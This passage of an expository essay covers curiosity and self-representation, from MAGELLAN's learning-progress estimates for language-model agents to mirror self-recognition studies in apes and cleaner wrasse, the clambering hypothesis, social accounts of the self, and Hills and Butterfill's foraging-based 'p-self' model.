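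Gaven and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 attempts with different ways of choosing goals. Among the methods that did not rely on experts to group the goals, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% for every type of goal. One of the others chose goals uniformly at random, and the other kept a separate record for each goal. Separate records are of limited use because 500,000 attempts at 25,000 goals average 20 per goal. MAGELLAN generalises, so a success with a tomato also raises its estimate for a carrot.

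This is better evidence for the value of a self-model than Haber and colleagues' comparisons. All the agents learned in the same way and differed only in how they chose what to practise. The agent that chose uniformly still practised without tracking its own ability, but tracking made practice much more efficient, provided that the estimates could generalise. The estimates also had to use a representation shaped by the agent's own results. When MAGELLAN made its estimates from the original, frozen language model, the agent never got past growing plants. General knowledge about plants and lions was apparently not enough to predict what this agent could do.

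MAGELLAN's average error on goals that the agent had never practised was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for estimates based on separate records, which predicted that the agent would fail at anything new. But MAGELLAN considerably overestimated the agent's chances of growing unfamiliar carnivores. The agent also learned faster when experts had sorted the goals into groups and put all the impossible ones together. Gaven and colleagues caution against applying their results to the real world, since they used only a small language model in a controlled setting.

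Whether this agent is curious is also debatable. MAGELLAN measures progress in skill, not in knowledge, and the agent earns rewards by achieving goals from a list someone else supplied. It is perhaps more like a violinist deciding which piece to practise than someone who wants to know what is in a box. The two motives may be related, though. Gaven and colleagues cite experiments in which people free to choose among activities monitored their own learning progress to decide what to explore.

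### Curiosity and ability

Csaky argues that curiosity is "inherently capability-relative", because an agent can be curious only about what it can in some sense perceive, model or act on. Hardly anyone a thousand years ago could have been curious about differential topology, a branch of modern mathematics. Csaky's paper is a draft position paper without experiments, but the behaviour of AIBO and MAGELLAN's agent gives the argument some support. AIBO began bashing a toy only after spending time on simpler movements, and MAGELLAN's agent began to practise growing herbivores soon after it started growing plants.

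An agent's abilities can limit its curiosity even if the agent does not represent those abilities. AIBO could not become interested in the next room because it could not walk there, and this would have been true even if it had kept no record of its errors. A drive for learning progress also does not easily explain why people wonder about things they are unlikely to learn, such as whether anything came before the Big Bang.

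Self-tracking directs an agent's effort towards what it can learn at the moment, which prediction error alone cannot do. But a record of past errors gives no information about activities unlike any the agent has tried. Oudeyer and colleagues' robots and MAGELLAN's agent therefore both need some random choices to start discovering where they can make progress.

None of this amounts to self-awareness. MAGELLAN's estimator receives a goal and a description of the scene, but nothing that identifies the agent. Its estimates are about this agent only because it learned from this agent's attempts. If engineers trained it on a different agent's results, it would predict that agent's successes instead and have no way to detect the difference. The same is true of the network that Haber and colleagues call a self-model, which receives images and a possible action and learns from whatever errors it is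 given. MAGELLAN measures improvement by subtracting one estimate from another, which doesn't require it to take the improvement to be its own, as a child must when she says "I'm getting better at this."

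## Large apes in fragile trees, and the rival account from social life

The rats and machines described so far explore without representing themselves as themselves. People do have this ability, so if curiosity did not make it necessary, something else probably did. Daniel Povinelli, who studies chimpanzees, and John Cant, who studies how primates move, proposed in *Arboreal Clambering and the Evolution of Self-Conception* (1995) that it began with heavy apes that had to avoid falling out of trees. Most other accounts trace self-awareness to the difficulty of living with companions who compete, cooperate and deceive. Both kinds try to explain why only some animals recognise themselves in mirrors.

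### Marks and mirrors

The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the standard test of self-recognition in 1970. He gave chimpanzees several days with a mirror, then anaesthetised them and put odourless, non-irritating red dye on places they could not see directly, such as an eyebrow ridge and the opposite ear. After they woke, he counted how often they touched the marks, first without a mirror and then with one. An animal passes if it touches the marks more with the mirror. Gallup also reported that chimpanzees looked at and smelled their fingers after touching the marks, as if they knew the red spots were on their own bodies.

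Wright's *The Tarzan Syndrome* describes how three of Povinelli's chimpanzees reacted when he brought a mirror into their compound for the first time in about a year. Apollo hooted and feinted, trying to get his reflection to play. Brandy stared at the mirror while repeating unusual gestures. Megan picked food from her teeth, inspected a spot on her eye and used the mirror to examine her genitals. Chimpanzees that have never seen a mirror usually go through these stages in the same order, over minutes to days. They treat the reflection as a stranger, then test how it responds to their movements, then use it to look at themselves.

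Brandy's gestures look a lot like exploration, since she apparently moved to see what the reflection would do. If so, curiosity may help a chimpanzee recognise itself, and can hardly require it to have done so already.

By the mid-1990s researchers had tried the mark test on dozens of species, including more than 20 species of monkey, and only great apes had passed. Human children begin to pass at about 18 to 24 months. In 1978 Gallup put a mirror in the cage of two macaques and left it there. Many years later, they would turn to face a person whose reflection they saw, so they had learned something about how the mirror worked, but they still threatened their own reflections as they would intruders.

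The results from chimpanzees are less clear than this suggests. Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, points out that Gallup and his associates reported totals for whole groups, which hid the differences between individuals. In a later experiment by Povinelli and others, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times per half hour without a mirror and 3.9 times with one. In another study, only one of 11 chimpanzees touched its marks more with the mirror, and the average fell from 3.3 to 2.9.

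Heyes suggested that the anaesthetic might explain even the positive results. The half-hour with the mirror always came after the period without it, so the chimpanzees might have touched their faces more because they were more awake by then. Monkeys rarely touch their faces, which could explain why they failed. She proposed comparing touches to the marked ear and eyebrow with touches to the unmarked ones, because recovery from an anaesthetic should affect both equally. Povinelli, Gallup and others published a comparison of this kind in 1997 and found that chimpanzees with a mirror touched the marked places more than the unmarked ones. So some chimpanzees probably use the mirror to find the marks, although many others fail the test.

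### From a bending branch to a self

Povinelli thought that social life could not explain this pattern. Monkeys have fairly complicated social lives and fail the test, while orangutans are among the most solitary primates and pass it. In 1989 and 1991 he joined Cant in the rainforest of northern Sumatra, where Cant was recording how monkeys, gibbons and orangutans moved through the trees. The two of them came up with the clambering hypothesis, which concerns the common ancestor of humans and the other great apes. This ancestor lived about 15 million years ago, in the Miocene. The argument has six steps:

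1. The ancestor lived in trees and weighed at least three times as much as the heaviest tree-living monkey.
2. Branches that would support a monkey bent or broke under the ancestor's weight.
3. A fall of ten metres or so to the forest floor could injure or kill it.
4. Repetitive climbing routines, such as the running and leaping of monkeys, often failed in these conditions.
5. Natural selection therefore favoured apes that could plan their movements, which required them to represent their own bodies as a cause of what the branches did.
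6. Once apes had this representation, they could use it for other purposes, such as working out that they were causing everything their reflection did.

Cant calls the way orangutans cross from tree to tree "clambering." An orangutan might hold a vine with one hand and a branch with the other, brace one foot against a trunk and reach for the next tree with the other foot. Cant noticed that orangutans often start a movement, stop, and do something different. This reminded Povinelli of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that infants become conscious of their actions and intentions when their habitual movements fail to get them what they want. In Povinelli's view, apes had experienced failures of this kind in the treetops for millions of years.

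Measurements of real branches support the early steps. A branch's compliance is the distance it moves for each unit of force, so:

distance the branch sags = compliance × weight of the animal

van Casteren, Sellers and colleagues (2013), in *Factors Affecting the Compliance and Sway Properties of Tree Branches*, measured compliance at 123 points on 30 branches in Sumatra. Suppose that a branch sags by one millimetre for each newton of force. An eight-kilogram monkey, which weighs about 78 newtons, would lower it by about 8 centimetres. A female orangutan of 40 kilograms would lower it by about 39 centimetres and a male of 80 kilograms by about 78, if the branch did not break first. The shortest gaps between trees are between the thin ends of branches, which sag most, so a heavy animal can make a gap considerably wider by trying to cross it.

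There is also good evidence that orangutans do not rely on a fixed routine. According to *Orangutans employ unique strategies to control branch flexibility*, they move their limbs in no regular order on the most flexible supports, which keeps the branch from swaying in time with their steps. They also keep several limbs in contact with their supports for long periods. *Orangutans utilise compliant branches to lower the energetic cost of locomotion* describes how they rock a flexible tree until it carries them within reach of the next one. Tecwyn (2014) notes in *Physical cognition in great apes* that they even choose branches for their nests partly by how the branches bend.

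The fifth step is much less secure. Van Casteren and colleagues found that a branch's diameter alone accounted for about 60% of the variation in compliance. Including its distance from the tip added less than two percentage points. An orangutan could therefore choose branches fairly well by sight, avoiding those below a certain thickness.

But the safe thickness depends on the orangutan's weight. Chappell, Phillips and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Ontogeny of Gap Crossing Behaviour in Bornean Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus wurmbii)* that adult males are about ten times the size of infants that are starting to move around independently. A growing orangutan therefore has to keep adjusting its idea of a safe branch, which it could do by noticing how far branches sag when it steps on them. This knowledge would carry information about its body and guide its climbing, so it would count as a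 simple self-model. A fly that predicts how its own turn will shift the scene has something similar.

Povinelli and Cant's account requires the ape to represent its body as an object with its own properties and to take those properties into account before it moves. If they are right, the ancestor had a bodily kind of self-awareness. This would not include thoughts about its mind or its past, and Povinelli says he does not imagine an orangutan reflecting on its age or wondering about its fate.

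On this account, monkeys never needed such a representation because they were light, so they fell less often and a fall did them less harm. Povinelli says a monkey can jump onto the end of a branch and just hold on when it bends. The primatologist Frans de Waal disagrees with the comparison because he thinks some South American spider monkeys climb in ways as complex and premeditated as an orangutan's clambering. If he is right, an animal can plan difficult crossings without being able to recognise itself. Povinelli could answer that spider monkeys survive more of their mistakes. This would explain why they need to plan less, but not how they plan without a concept of themselves.

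### The trouble with gorillas

Gorillas share an ancestor with orangutans and chimpanzees, so on the clambering hypothesis they should have inherited the ability. *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* reports an experiment in which Gallup and Susan Suarez gave four gorillas a mirror for five hours a day over 16 days, then marked their wrists and faces. The gorillas took an interest in the marks on their wrists, so they did care about marks, but they never touched the ones on their faces.

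*Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (Murray, Anderson and Gallup, 2022) reviews 21 studies of gorillas and mirrors. Eight of the 15 studies that used a mark test reported that a gorilla had touched the mark, but some of these successes are doubtful. Otto, a 45-year-old gorilla, found the paint on his face after some of it came off on a water bottle. Mopie failed several tests at 22 and used a mirror to remove a sticker from himself at 25, but only after researchers had trained him to remove dots. The methods improved over the years but the results did not become more positive, so poor methods alone do not explain why gorillas do badly.

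Povinelli proposes that gorillas came to live mostly on the ground, where they no longer needed the ability, and that changes in their development switched it off. Gallup similarly suggested in 1997 that gorillas may have lost the ability through genetic drift, meaning random changes in how common a gene is, and that chimpanzees may now be losing it. These suggestions could be true, but they make the hypothesis harder to test, because it can then explain a gorilla's success by inheritance from a clambering ancestor and a gorilla's failure by a more recent loss of the ability.

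Gorillas also still climb trees. King, Chappell and colleagues (2025) followed a wild group in Gabon for a year for *The locomotor ecology of wild western lowland gorillas*, which describes these gorillas as the largest apes that habitually use trees. An adult male weighs far more than an orangutan, so he seems to have even more reason to keep his own weight in mind when climbing.

A simpler explanation is that gorillas avoid eye contact and dislike looking at a face in a mirror. Utrecht University's *Gorillas match chimpanzees in self-awareness study* describes a test, published in 2025, that doesn't use a mirror. Apes had to open the lid of a box to get food. Sometimes the researchers put the box on a pole, so an ape had to sit on the lid and then get off before the lid would open. Gorillas realised this as quickly as chimpanzees did.

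This task tests the clambering hypothesis more directly than the mirror test does, because the ape's own body causes the problem. If gorillas can represent their bodies as obstacles, they may never have lost the ability to represent themselves, and there would be no loss for life on the ground to explain. But dogs have passed a similar test, in which they had to step off a mat to hand over a toy tied to it. Dogs do not pass the mark test, and their ancestors did not clamber through treetops. Either dogs learned to treat their bodies as obstacles for some other reason, or the task requires less self-representation than it appears to.

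### A fish that scrapes its throat

Since 1995 several animals other than great apes have passed versions of the mark test. In 2001 researchers reported that two bottlenose dolphins twisted in front of a mirror to look at marks on their bodies. In 2006 one of three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo repeatedly touched a mark on her head with her trunk. Two of five magpies scratched at coloured stickers on their throats in an experiment published in 2008, although a later attempt to replicate the result failed.

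The most surprising candidate is the cleaner wrasse, a finger-length reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that wrasse went through much the same stages as chimpanzees. They first attacked their reflections, then made odd movements in front of the mirror, such as swimming upside down, and then calmed down and spent time looking at it. The researchers put a small brown mark that looked like a parasite under the skin of the throat. Three of the four fish tested scraped their throats against the bottom of the tank after looking in the mirror. They did not do so when the mark was transparent or when they had no mirror. By 2022 Kohda's group had tested 18 fish, and 17 had passed. Wrasse ignored blue and green marks, which do not look like parasites.

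Gallup and others remain doubtful. One objection is that a mark under the skin might itch. The transparent mark should itch just as much, though, so itching is unlikely to be the full explanation. Another objection is that a wrasse spends its life looking for small brown spots on other fish, so it may react to one without recognising itself. This does not clearly explain why seeing a parasite on another fish would make a wrasse scrape its own throat.

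In 2023 Kohda's group reported that wrasse with experience of mirrors attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. The fish also left a picture alone if it combined their own face with a stranger's body. A photograph does not move when the fish moves, so the wrasse must have remembered what they looked like.

In 2024 the group tested whether wrasse also knew their own size, which usually decides who wins a fight. Fish that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of wrasse both 10% larger and 10% smaller than themselves. After passing the mark test, the same fish still attacked the smaller rivals but mostly left the larger ones alone. If a mirror was available while they faced a larger rival, they often went back to it, and the researchers think the fish were checking their own size.

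This result matters for the clambering hypothesis because a wrasse apparently uses a representation of its own body to decide what it can safely do, which is very close to what Povinelli and Cant attributed to heavy apes. Yet a wrasse weighs a few grams and lives in water, where it cannot fall. The finding comes largely from one research group and would be more convincing if others replicated it.

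The hypothesis could still hold for apes alone, because separate lineages can evolve the same ability for different reasons. But it would lose much of its support. In the 1990s Povinelli defended it by saying that only the great apes and humans recognised themselves in mirrors and that nobody else had explained why. De Waal told Wright at the time that he saw self-awareness as a continuum that "probably runs from fish to humans", and that mirrors tested for one of the higher levels. The wrasse fit de Waal's view better than Povinelli's.

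### Does the reflection have to be "me"?

Heyes argues that passing the mark test would not show that an animal has a concept of itself, even if the result were beyond doubt. An animal that walks through a wood without hitting the trees already distinguishes its own body from everything else. A mirror provides the same sort of information about the body, but in an unusual place. To use that information, the animal has to learn that what it sees in the mirror matches what it feels itself doing.

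Povinelli came to a similar view. He suggested that a chimpanzee may notice that its reflection moves as it does, and treat the two as equivalent, without thinking that the reflection is itself. Some of the evidence came from children. In the mid-1990s, he and his colleagues secretly put stickers on children's heads during a game and showed them a video of the game a few minutes later. Most four-year-olds reached up to remove the sticker, but most two- and three-year-olds did not, even though children that age generally pass the mirror test. To pass that test, the younger children apparently rely on the match between the movements they see and the movements they feel, which a recording does not provide.

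Experiments with monkeys support this interpretation. Liangtang Chang and colleagues trained rhesus macaques to touch spots of laser light on their faces, at first with a laser they could feel as well as see in a mirror. The monkeys later touched marks they could only see. Without further training, they also used the mirror to examine parts of their bodies that were normally out of sight. They probably learned to connect places in the mirror with places on their skin, rather than gaining from a few weeks of practice a concept of self that macaques otherwise lack.

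An earlier claim about macaques is weaker. Two monkeys seemed to examine themselves in mirrors after surgeons fitted implants to their heads. National Geographic's *Monkey self recognition not so fast* reports the objection that the monkeys could feel the implants, so they might have explored the implants without a mirror. All the monkeys in that study failed the mark test.

Povinelli eventually came to doubt the fifth step of his own hypothesis also. *Of apes & men* (Povinelli, 2004) explains that more than 200 studies had changed his mind about chimpanzees. He now thought that they form concepts only of things they can observe, such as branches and facial expressions, and not of forces or beliefs, which they cannot observe. *In Search of Balance*, by Buckner, reviews a later book in which Povinelli and colleagues concluded from more than 30 experiments that chimpanzees have no concept of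 weight. Buckner questions some of their assumptions. If their conclusion is right, though, a chimpanzee cannot think that its own weight will break a branch. It could still learn which branches sag when it climbs onto them, but a monkey could presumably learn that too.

In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, Povinelli (2020) goes further and argues that the usual experiments cannot show whether animals have such concepts at all. Any thought about something unobservable has to start from what the animal perceives, and in his view those perceptions are always enough to explain the behaviour. Applied to mirrors, the argument would be that a chimpanzee has to match the reflection's movements with its own before it can think "that is me". Once it has made the match, it can find the red mark whether or not it has the thought.

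This seems right about the standard mark test, which a chimpanzee could pass by tracking its own actions. The results with photographs of wrasse are harder to explain this way, because a photograph has no movements for the fish to match. But the fish could produce part of these results by remembering a picture of a face and habitually not attacking it. It would then have a lasting self-model of its appearance and size without necessarily representing itself as itself.

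### Knowing oneself in order to know others

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey set out the best-known social account in *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976). He asked why apes can solve difficult problems in the laboratory when finding food in the forest seems fairly easy for them. He answered that the hard problems in an ape's life come from other apes. Unlike a fruit tree, a rival reacts to what the ape does and may try to mislead it.

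In work over the next few years, Humphrey argued that knowing one's own mind helps with these problems. Suppose a chimpanzee has been hungry and noticed how hunger made it act. When it sees another chimpanzee that has not eaten all day, it can use its own experience to predict that this one will take risks for food. Without such self-knowledge, it would have to learn how hungry chimpanzees behave by watching many of them. On this account, selection favoured awareness of one's own mental states because it helps predict what others will do. This awareness is a more demanding kind of self-representation than the clambering hypothesis requires.

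Gallup connected the idea to mirrors by proposing that an animal able to recognise itself can also use its own experience to understand what others are going through. If he is right, species that pass the mark test should show some understanding of what others see, want or know.

Povinelli spent years testing this on the chimpanzees at his research centre in Louisiana, and they mostly failed. They learned to choose whichever of two cups an experimenter pointed at, but they did it by picking the cup nearest her hand, and they guessed when her hand was equally far from both. In another test, an experimenter looked towards a point between two boxes, one of which was behind a partition that blocked his view. The chimpanzees followed his gaze but chose the hidden box almost as often as the visible one. They also begged for food from a person with a bucket over her head as often as from someone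 carrying a bucket on her shoulder. Two-year-old children do much better in a similar situation, asking the person whose mouth is covered rather than the one whose eyes are.

Povinelli concluded that chimpanzees might understand themselves without understanding others. If so, self-awareness must have evolved for some reason other than helping apes read each other's minds. But begging from people is an odd way to test whether chimpanzees understand others, and they do better when they compete. In experiments published in 2000, low-ranking chimpanzees went mainly for food that a dominant chimpanzee could not see.

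A 2019 study by Fumihiro Kano and colleagues comes closer to what Humphrey had in mind. Apes first looked at a new barrier from close up. It was opaque for some of them and see-through for others, though the two kinds looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a film in which someone went behind such a barrier while an object was moved from its hiding place. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque tended to look towards the place where the person had last seen the object. They had apparently used their own experience of seeing, or not seeing, through the barrier to predict what the person would do. The apes had never watched anyone else use such a barrier, so it is a strain to argue, as Povinelli probably would, that they had only learned what individuals do behind one.

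Murray and colleagues note that chimpanzees that grow up in isolation fail to recognise themselves, which also seems to favour the social account. This suggests that an individual needs company to develop the ability, but it doesn't show that the ability evolved for dealing with company. Isolation also harms chimpanzees in many other ways, any of which could affect how they behave in front of a mirror.

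In *When and Why Did the Human Self Evolve?*, Sedikides, Skowronski and Dunbar discuss a more elaborate ability, which they call the symbolic self. It is the ability to think about oneself and store the results in memory, often in words. A person's symbolic self includes memories of her past, hopes for her future, her place in a group and her beliefs about how others see her. This covers awareness of both one's own mind and one's life over time. They accept that other great apes have a simple form of the symbolic self.

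Sedikides and colleagues trace the human version to *Homo ergaster* and *Homo erectus*, which appeared less than two million years ago. These species had larger brains than their predecessors, made stone tools to a regular design, controlled fire by about 790,000 years ago and lived in larger groups with shifting alliances. Even communicating by gesture would have required an individual to know what it wanted to convey, what others already knew and how they might react. The account is only partly social, since it also includes tool-making, hunting and changes in climate.

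Mark Leary and Nicole Buttermore prefer a much later date, 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, when art, body ornaments and ritual burials became widespread. They point out that wolves and even wasps hunt cooperatively, so cooperative hunting is poor evidence of a self. This objection is fair, but people might have thought about themselves long before they made anything that would survive in the ground. Sedikides and colleagues themselves quote an archaeologist's complaint that social organisation is "unexcavatable".

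### Heavy or light, solitary or social

The clambering hypothesis predicts that heavy climbers will recognise themselves whether or not they are social, while a simple social account predicts that animals with complicated social lives will do so, whatever they weigh. The table compares these predictions with the results so far.

| Animal | Heavy climber? | Social life | Clambering predicts | Social account predicts | Mark test |
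|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orangutan | Yes | Mostly solitary | Pass | Fail | Passes |
| Chimpanzee | Yes, though often on the ground | Large, shifting groups | Pass | Pass | Some pass |
| Gorilla | Yes, though mostly on the ground | Stable groups | Pass, unless lost | Pass | Mixed |
| Gibbon | No, it is light | Small families | Fail | Unclear | Fails |
| Macaque | No, it is light | Large groups | Fail | Pass | Fails without training |
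| Asian elephant | No | Close-knit herds | Fail | Pass | One of three passed |
| Cleaner wrasse | No | Deals with many other fish | Fail | Pass | Nearly all passed |

Orangutans and macaques fit the clambering hypothesis better, while elephants and wrasse fit the social account. A wrasse has a complicated social life for a fish. It prefers to eat its clients' mucus, which annoys them, and it behaves better when other potential clients are watching. Supporters of the social account could add that orangutans spend years with their mothers and may descend from more sociable apes. But the claim about descent has the same weakness as the explanation for gorillas, because nobody can observe the ancestor.

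The great apes also provide less evidence than four unrelated species would. They share a recent ancestor, so their success may reflect a single evolutionary event. Anything else this ancestor had, such as a large brain or a long childhood, would fit the results from apes and monkeys equally well. To separate the effects of weight and ancestry, researchers would need to study heavy climbers that are not apes. The sun bear is one candidate, since it climbs well, lives mostly alone and can weigh as much as a female orangutan.

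Orangutans could provide another test. If planning a crossing requires a representation of one's own body, young orangutans should begin to pass the mark test at about the age when they start crossing difficult gaps without help. Those that pass should also be better than those that fail at predicting whether an unfamiliar branch will hold them. So far, the evidence of how orangutans move through the trees shows that they face the problem Povinelli and Cant describe, but not how they solve it.

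The two accounts may be compatible, because they explain different things. Heavy apes could have come to represent their bodies because they might fall, and later apes could have come to represent their own minds because they had to deal with others. On either account, curiosity probably came before the self-concept. Rats explore without any external reward, and so do monkeys, whose ancestors separated from those of rats long before the Miocene. If their common ancestor was also curious, a self-concept that first appeared in Miocene apes came far too late for curiosity to have depended on it. The wrasse make this conclusion less certain, because if they are self-aware, some form of self-awareness could be as old as the earliest fish.

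## Foraging, imagined action and the first sense of self

An orangutan that plans a crossing before it leaves its branch has to consider movements it has not yet made. According to the clambering hypothesis, heavy apes faced this problem in dangerous trees. Hills and Butterfill (2015), in *From foraging to autonoetic consciousness*, argue that many more animals, including rats, imagine their actions, and that a simple sense of self began with this ability. In their account, animals first explored their surroundings, and some later came to explore their memories using the same mechanisms. They argue that these animals had to distinguish what they imagined from what they were really doing, and that the self first served this purpose.

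If this argument is right, self-representation began as a by-product of a new kind of exploration, and exploration does not depend on it. The early steps of the argument have much better support than the last one.

### When to leave a bush

An animal that has found food must choose between exploiting it and exploring for something better. Suppose a bird finds ten berries in its first minute at a bush, six in the second, three in the third and one in the fourth. The table shows how many berries it gets per minute, including flight time between bushes, if it spends the same amount of time at each bush.

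| Minutes at each bush | Berries | Per minute, two-minute flight | Per minute, six-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 19 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The bird should leave after two minutes if the next bush is near and after three if it is far. In general, an animal should move on sooner when its food runs out quickly or the next patch is close.

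Food often comes in patches without clear edges, so many animals use a rougher method called area-restricted search. They search closely where they have just found food, and range more widely the longer they go without finding more. A housefly that finds a drop of sugar solution starts turning more sharply, which keeps it nearby, and then gradually straightens its path. The method works because food tends to be clustered. Most seeds, for example, fall near the parent plant.

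After researchers take the roundworm *C. elegans* away from food, it searches locally at first, then switches to long, directed movements. It makes many sharp turns in the first five minutes and far fewer between 30 and 35 minutes. By then, its body also bends about 22% less deeply, according to *A Conserved Dopamine-Cholecystokinin Signaling Pathway Shapes Context–Dependent Caenorhabditis elegans Behavior*. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* notes that a brief touch of food restarts the local search. The worm may need little more for this than a signal that fades with the time since its last meal.

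Hills, Brockie and Maricq (2004), in *Dopamine and Glutamate Control Area-Restricted Search Behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that destroying the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, or blocking its effects with a drug stopped worms from searching this way. *A guide to area‐restricted search* adds that soaking the worms without these neurons in dopamine restored the behaviour. Dopamine did not help mutants with faulty signalling by glutamate, another messenger, so it probably acts before glutamate in the same pathway.

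Even some single-celled organisms use area-restricted search, so it requires neither a self nor a nervous system. It does not require curiosity either, because the worm is looking for food. Hills and Butterfill's account therefore implies that exploration came before the self, but does not by itself imply that curiosity did.

### Searching a memory

Someone naming as many animals as possible might say "cat, dog, hamster", pause, and then say "lion, tiger, leopard". People usually name similar animals in clusters and occasionally jump to a new cluster, much as a fly searches around one drop of sugar before moving on. They do the same when they make words from a set of letters. They might go from ROPE to ROTE to NOTE, changing one letter each time, and then jump to RENT and PENT.

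The resemblance could be a coincidence. In *Search in External and Internal Spaces*, Hills, Todd and Goldstone therefore tested whether one kind of search affects the other. They asked 41 students to make words from sets of letters such as SULMPA, which yields SLAP and PLUM. The students could leave a set whenever they liked, but had to wait 15 seconds for the next. They then steered an icon around a blank screen to find hidden pixels. The pixels lay in four large patches for 19 students and in 624 tiny ones for the other 22. Finally, all the students went back to making words.

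The students who had searched the large patches now stayed with each set of letters about 17 seconds longer than before, and the others stayed about 16 seconds less. After finding their last word in a set, the first group kept trying for 21.2 seconds and the second for 13.8. The first group had also found far more pixels, which might have made them expect more words, but the number of pixels a student found did not predict the change. The number of keys they had pressed, which the researchers used as a measure of alertness, did not predict it either. Students who explored more of the screen tended to leave each set of letters sooner. In a later experiment, people who collected things from known places without searching showed no such carry-over.

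Something clearly carries over from one search to the other, but it need not be a mechanism that evolved for foraging. The students may simply have learned that persistence works, just as someone who finds a bargain at the back of one shop might look harder in the next.

The other evidence is that dopamine affects searching in worms, exploration in rats, and attention and mental flexibility in people. Hills (2006) points out that dopamine and glutamate interact in similar ways in the worm's search and in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the vertebrate brain that help control movement. Dopamine does many things, though, so its role in all these behaviours does not prove that they share an origin. Hills and Butterfill accept that their evidence is not decisive, but say they know of no more plausible explanation.

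The rest of their argument does not really depend on this step, because an animal that imagines its actions has to keep them separate from real ones, however it came to imagine them.

### A rat at a fork

A rat that reaches a fork in a maze sometimes stops and appears to deliberate before choosing. In the 1930s psychologists named this behaviour vicarious trial and error because they thought the rat was trying out its options without taking them. Rats that did this more often later performed better.

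Hills and Butterfill describe an experiment that Tolman and Gleitman published in 1949. A rat explored a T-shaped maze with food in a lit box at one end and in a dark box at the other. The experimenters then gave it electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. When they put it back in the maze, it went to the lit box, although nothing bad had happened to it in the maze. Perhaps it looked ahead from the junction, recalled the dark box, and was reminded of the shocks. The behaviour alone cannot establish this, because a rat that could detect the dark box from the junction might just have avoided it.

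Brain recordings are more convincing. In 2007 Johnson and Redish reported that when a rat paused at a choice point, its place cells fired in the order they would if it were running down one of the arms. These sweeps followed one route at a time and ended with activity in parts of the brain that respond to reward. They were most common when the rat had little experience of the choice, and became rarer as one option proved better.

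The sweeps don't just repeat habitual routes. In 2010 Gupta and others found that rats replayed the possible routes more evenly, rather than mainly the one they had taken most often. In 2013 Pfeiffer and Foster reported sequences that predicted where a rat would go next, including along new routes to places it already knew. Hills and Butterfill call this "embodied prospective foraging", in which the animal searches its memory much as it would search the ground.

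It is less clear that the rat is imagining *itself* running. A sweep of place cells might represent only what lies down the left arm, just as a person can look at a map of a street without picturing herself walking along it. Hills and Butterfill assume that the rat's memories include a point of view from which to act. They accept that this is an open question, but think the next step holds even if the assumption is false.

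### Why imagined strawberries must stay uneaten

The simplest explanation of the sweeps is that the rat's brain blocks the last stage of movement and otherwise carries on as if the rat had moved. Each imagined step triggers the memory of the next until the route ends. The brain repeats this with other routes until one looks clearly better, then lifts the block. Hills and Butterfill call this the naive inhibition model, and they think it fits the recordings but would be disastrous for the rat.

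Suppose the rat imagines running left and eating all the strawberries there. If its brain treats the imagined meal as real, it will record that the strawberries are gone. The rat will then turn right, away from the food it has just worked out how to reach.

The rat could correct some mistakes of this kind with its senses, because its stomach would still be empty and it could see that it was still at the fork. But nothing at the fork would correct a false memory of food that is out of sight. The brain also cannot solve the problem by discarding everything it imagines, because imagining would then be useless. If the dark box reminds the rat of a shock, that memory has to affect its choice.

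Hills and Butterfill therefore propose a better model with three steps:

1. **Clone.** The brain marks off an imagined animal from the actual one, starting from the rat's present state and memories. It need not literally make a copy.
2. **Simulate.** The imagined rat takes one route. Any changes to its hunger, its position or the food affect only the imagined rat.
3. **Merge.** When the route ends, the brain keeps some of the results, such as where the food is, and drops others, such as the food having been eaten.

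They do not specify what the merge should keep. If each route returned only a single score, the rat would not be prepared for the particular predator it might meet or know how to escape. If each route returned everything, the strawberries would be gone again.

They call each imagined route a "q-self", because it is a query about a possible future. They call the actual animal the "p-self", or primal self, and also "Self 0.1". The p-self exists only while the animal is imagining. The rat need not connect today's p-self with yesterday's, or have any idea that it has a life.

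### Is a tag enough?

If the rat's brain only has to tag some events as imagined, it is fair to ask why this should count as a self. A bank testing new software may send imaginary payments through it, each tagged so that no money leaves anyone's account, but the tag does not give the bank's computer a sense of self.

Hills and Butterfill answer, in effect, that the tag is enough if the system imagines sequences of points of view and treats one sequence as its actual one when it makes decisions. Any such system has a p-self, "whatever the mechanism used to make the distinction", and they expect that some robots could have one. The bank's software would not qualify, because it has no point of view. Hills and Butterfill also stress that the distinction between actual and imagined matters to an animal, because only real food keeps it alive.

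Hills and Butterfill even allow for cases without an explicit tag. People tell real memories from imagined ones partly by the quality of the information in them, and sometimes get it wrong, which can produce a false memory. Hills and Butterfill count this imperfect method as distinguishing the self too.

The tag in their answer seems to mark the wrong distinction. They claim that telling actual actions from imagined ones "just is distinguishing the self from things that are not the self". But the rat at the fork and the rat it imagines eating strawberries are the same rat, so the tag separates what is happening to that rat from what might happen to it.

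The two distinctions come apart in an animal that can also imagine what others will do. A chimpanzee might consider four events:

| | Its own action | A rival's action |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual** | It sits on a branch | The rival sits below |
| **Imagined** | It climbs down for a fig | The rival gets there first |

A tag for "imagined" separates the rows, but it does not help the chimpanzee separate the columns, which it has to do to represent itself as itself.

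Hills and Butterfill could reply that a rat imagines only its own actions, so it never has to distinguish them from another animal's. This may be true, but then the rat doesn't need to represent any action as its own.

A car's navigation system is another awkward case. It plans and compares several routes from the car's present position, keeping the car's actual position separate throughout. If this counts as a sequence of points of view, the device has a p-self; if not, a p-self requires something besides the tag. Hills and Butterfill say that the p-self is in some minimal sense a subject of experience, which would exclude the device. However, they infer this from the need to keep imagined rewards apart from actual ones, and it is hard to see why that would require any experience.

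Newen and Montemayor make a similar point in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* about the brain's ability to distinguish real perceptions from noise. They argue that this ability does not have to be conscious if it only involves registering which information to act on. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet what is there can still guide their actions.

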